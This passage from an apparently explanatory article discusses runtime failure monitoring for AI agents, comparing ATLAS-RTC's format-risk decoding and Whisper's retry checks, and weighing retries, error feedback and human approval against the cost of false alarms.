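*ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, malformed output. It checks the model's token distribution before each token and estimates the risk that the output will break the required format. The estimate uses entropy, the highest token probability and the total probability of tokens that the format forbids. As risk rises, the program first nudges the probabilities, then lowers the temperature, then blocks forbidden tokens. At the highest risk, it deletes at most a few tokens and tries again.

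With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of valid tool calls on the first attempt from 28% to 58%, and the share of valid JSON outputs from 57% to 77%. Entropy may have contributed little to these gains, because the program tracks which tokens the format allows at each point and can often predict an error without measuring uncertainty. The method made results worse for formats with multi-line text. It also doesn't ensure that the content is correct, since a well-formed call can still name the wrong customer.

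Whisper, the speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses two simple checks that complement each other well. Its open-source code first transcribes each stretch of audio at temperature 0. It tries again at a higher temperature if the text is more than 2.4 times as long as its compressed version, or if the average log-probability per token is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 0.37). It retries up to five times, raising the temperature by 0.2 each time. Repeated phrases compress very well, so the first check catches loops, including those in which the model is confident. The second catches text that the model was unsure of.

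An agent monitor could compress the recent action log in the same way, which might catch the alternating calls and longer cycles that a count of identical calls misses. The retry is harder to copy because an agent's actions, unlike audio transcription, can have lasting effects.

### Matching the response to the alarm

Raising the temperature is also less practical for agents than it was for Whisper. It removed only some loops in terminal agents, as did summarising the history. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that two Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept the setting but ignore it. A developer using either Google model could raise the temperature after every alarm without noticing that it had no effect.

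A failed direct check identifies what went wrong, so the monitor can report it to the agent. Dubey rewound 55 failed runs to the last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, and raised success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. Adding the values the check had found fixed only 36%, so showing the agent where to look apparently helped more than giving it the answer.

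Retrying did little for loops and chains of tool errors, because a broken tool returned the same broken result. It was more useful to end the run and hand the problem to someone else, which happened after 10 steps instead of 30 in five test loops. For a malformed tool call, retrying that call is enough. A drop in the estimated quality of a whole category calls for a closer look at a sample of its runs.

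An entropy alarm doesn't identify the fault or its location, so it should first trigger another check. This could be a repeat counter, which takes almost no computation, or the monitor could have a second model read the run. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash for this, and it detected 55% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose one run in ten fails and the entropy alarm and Gemini make independent errors. Requiring both to flag a run would raise the share of correct alarms from 26% with entropy alone to about 79%, but the pair would catch only 30% of failures.

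That trade may be acceptable when a failure only wastes time, but it is riskier when the agent can spend money or delete data. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, points out that agents act directly on other systems, so their failures can cause financial loss or safety risks. For such actions, pausing for human approval is safer than restarting the agent, because a restart can't undo a payment.

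The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. An extra check takes a fraction of a second or one model call, while a needless restart throws away sound work and may lead to a worse answer. Human review takes a lot of time when failures are rare. Based on the monitor's results on real agents, a reviewer who needs ten minutes for each alarm would spend about 38 minutes per failure found when one run in ten fails, and about two and three-quarter hours when one in fifty does.
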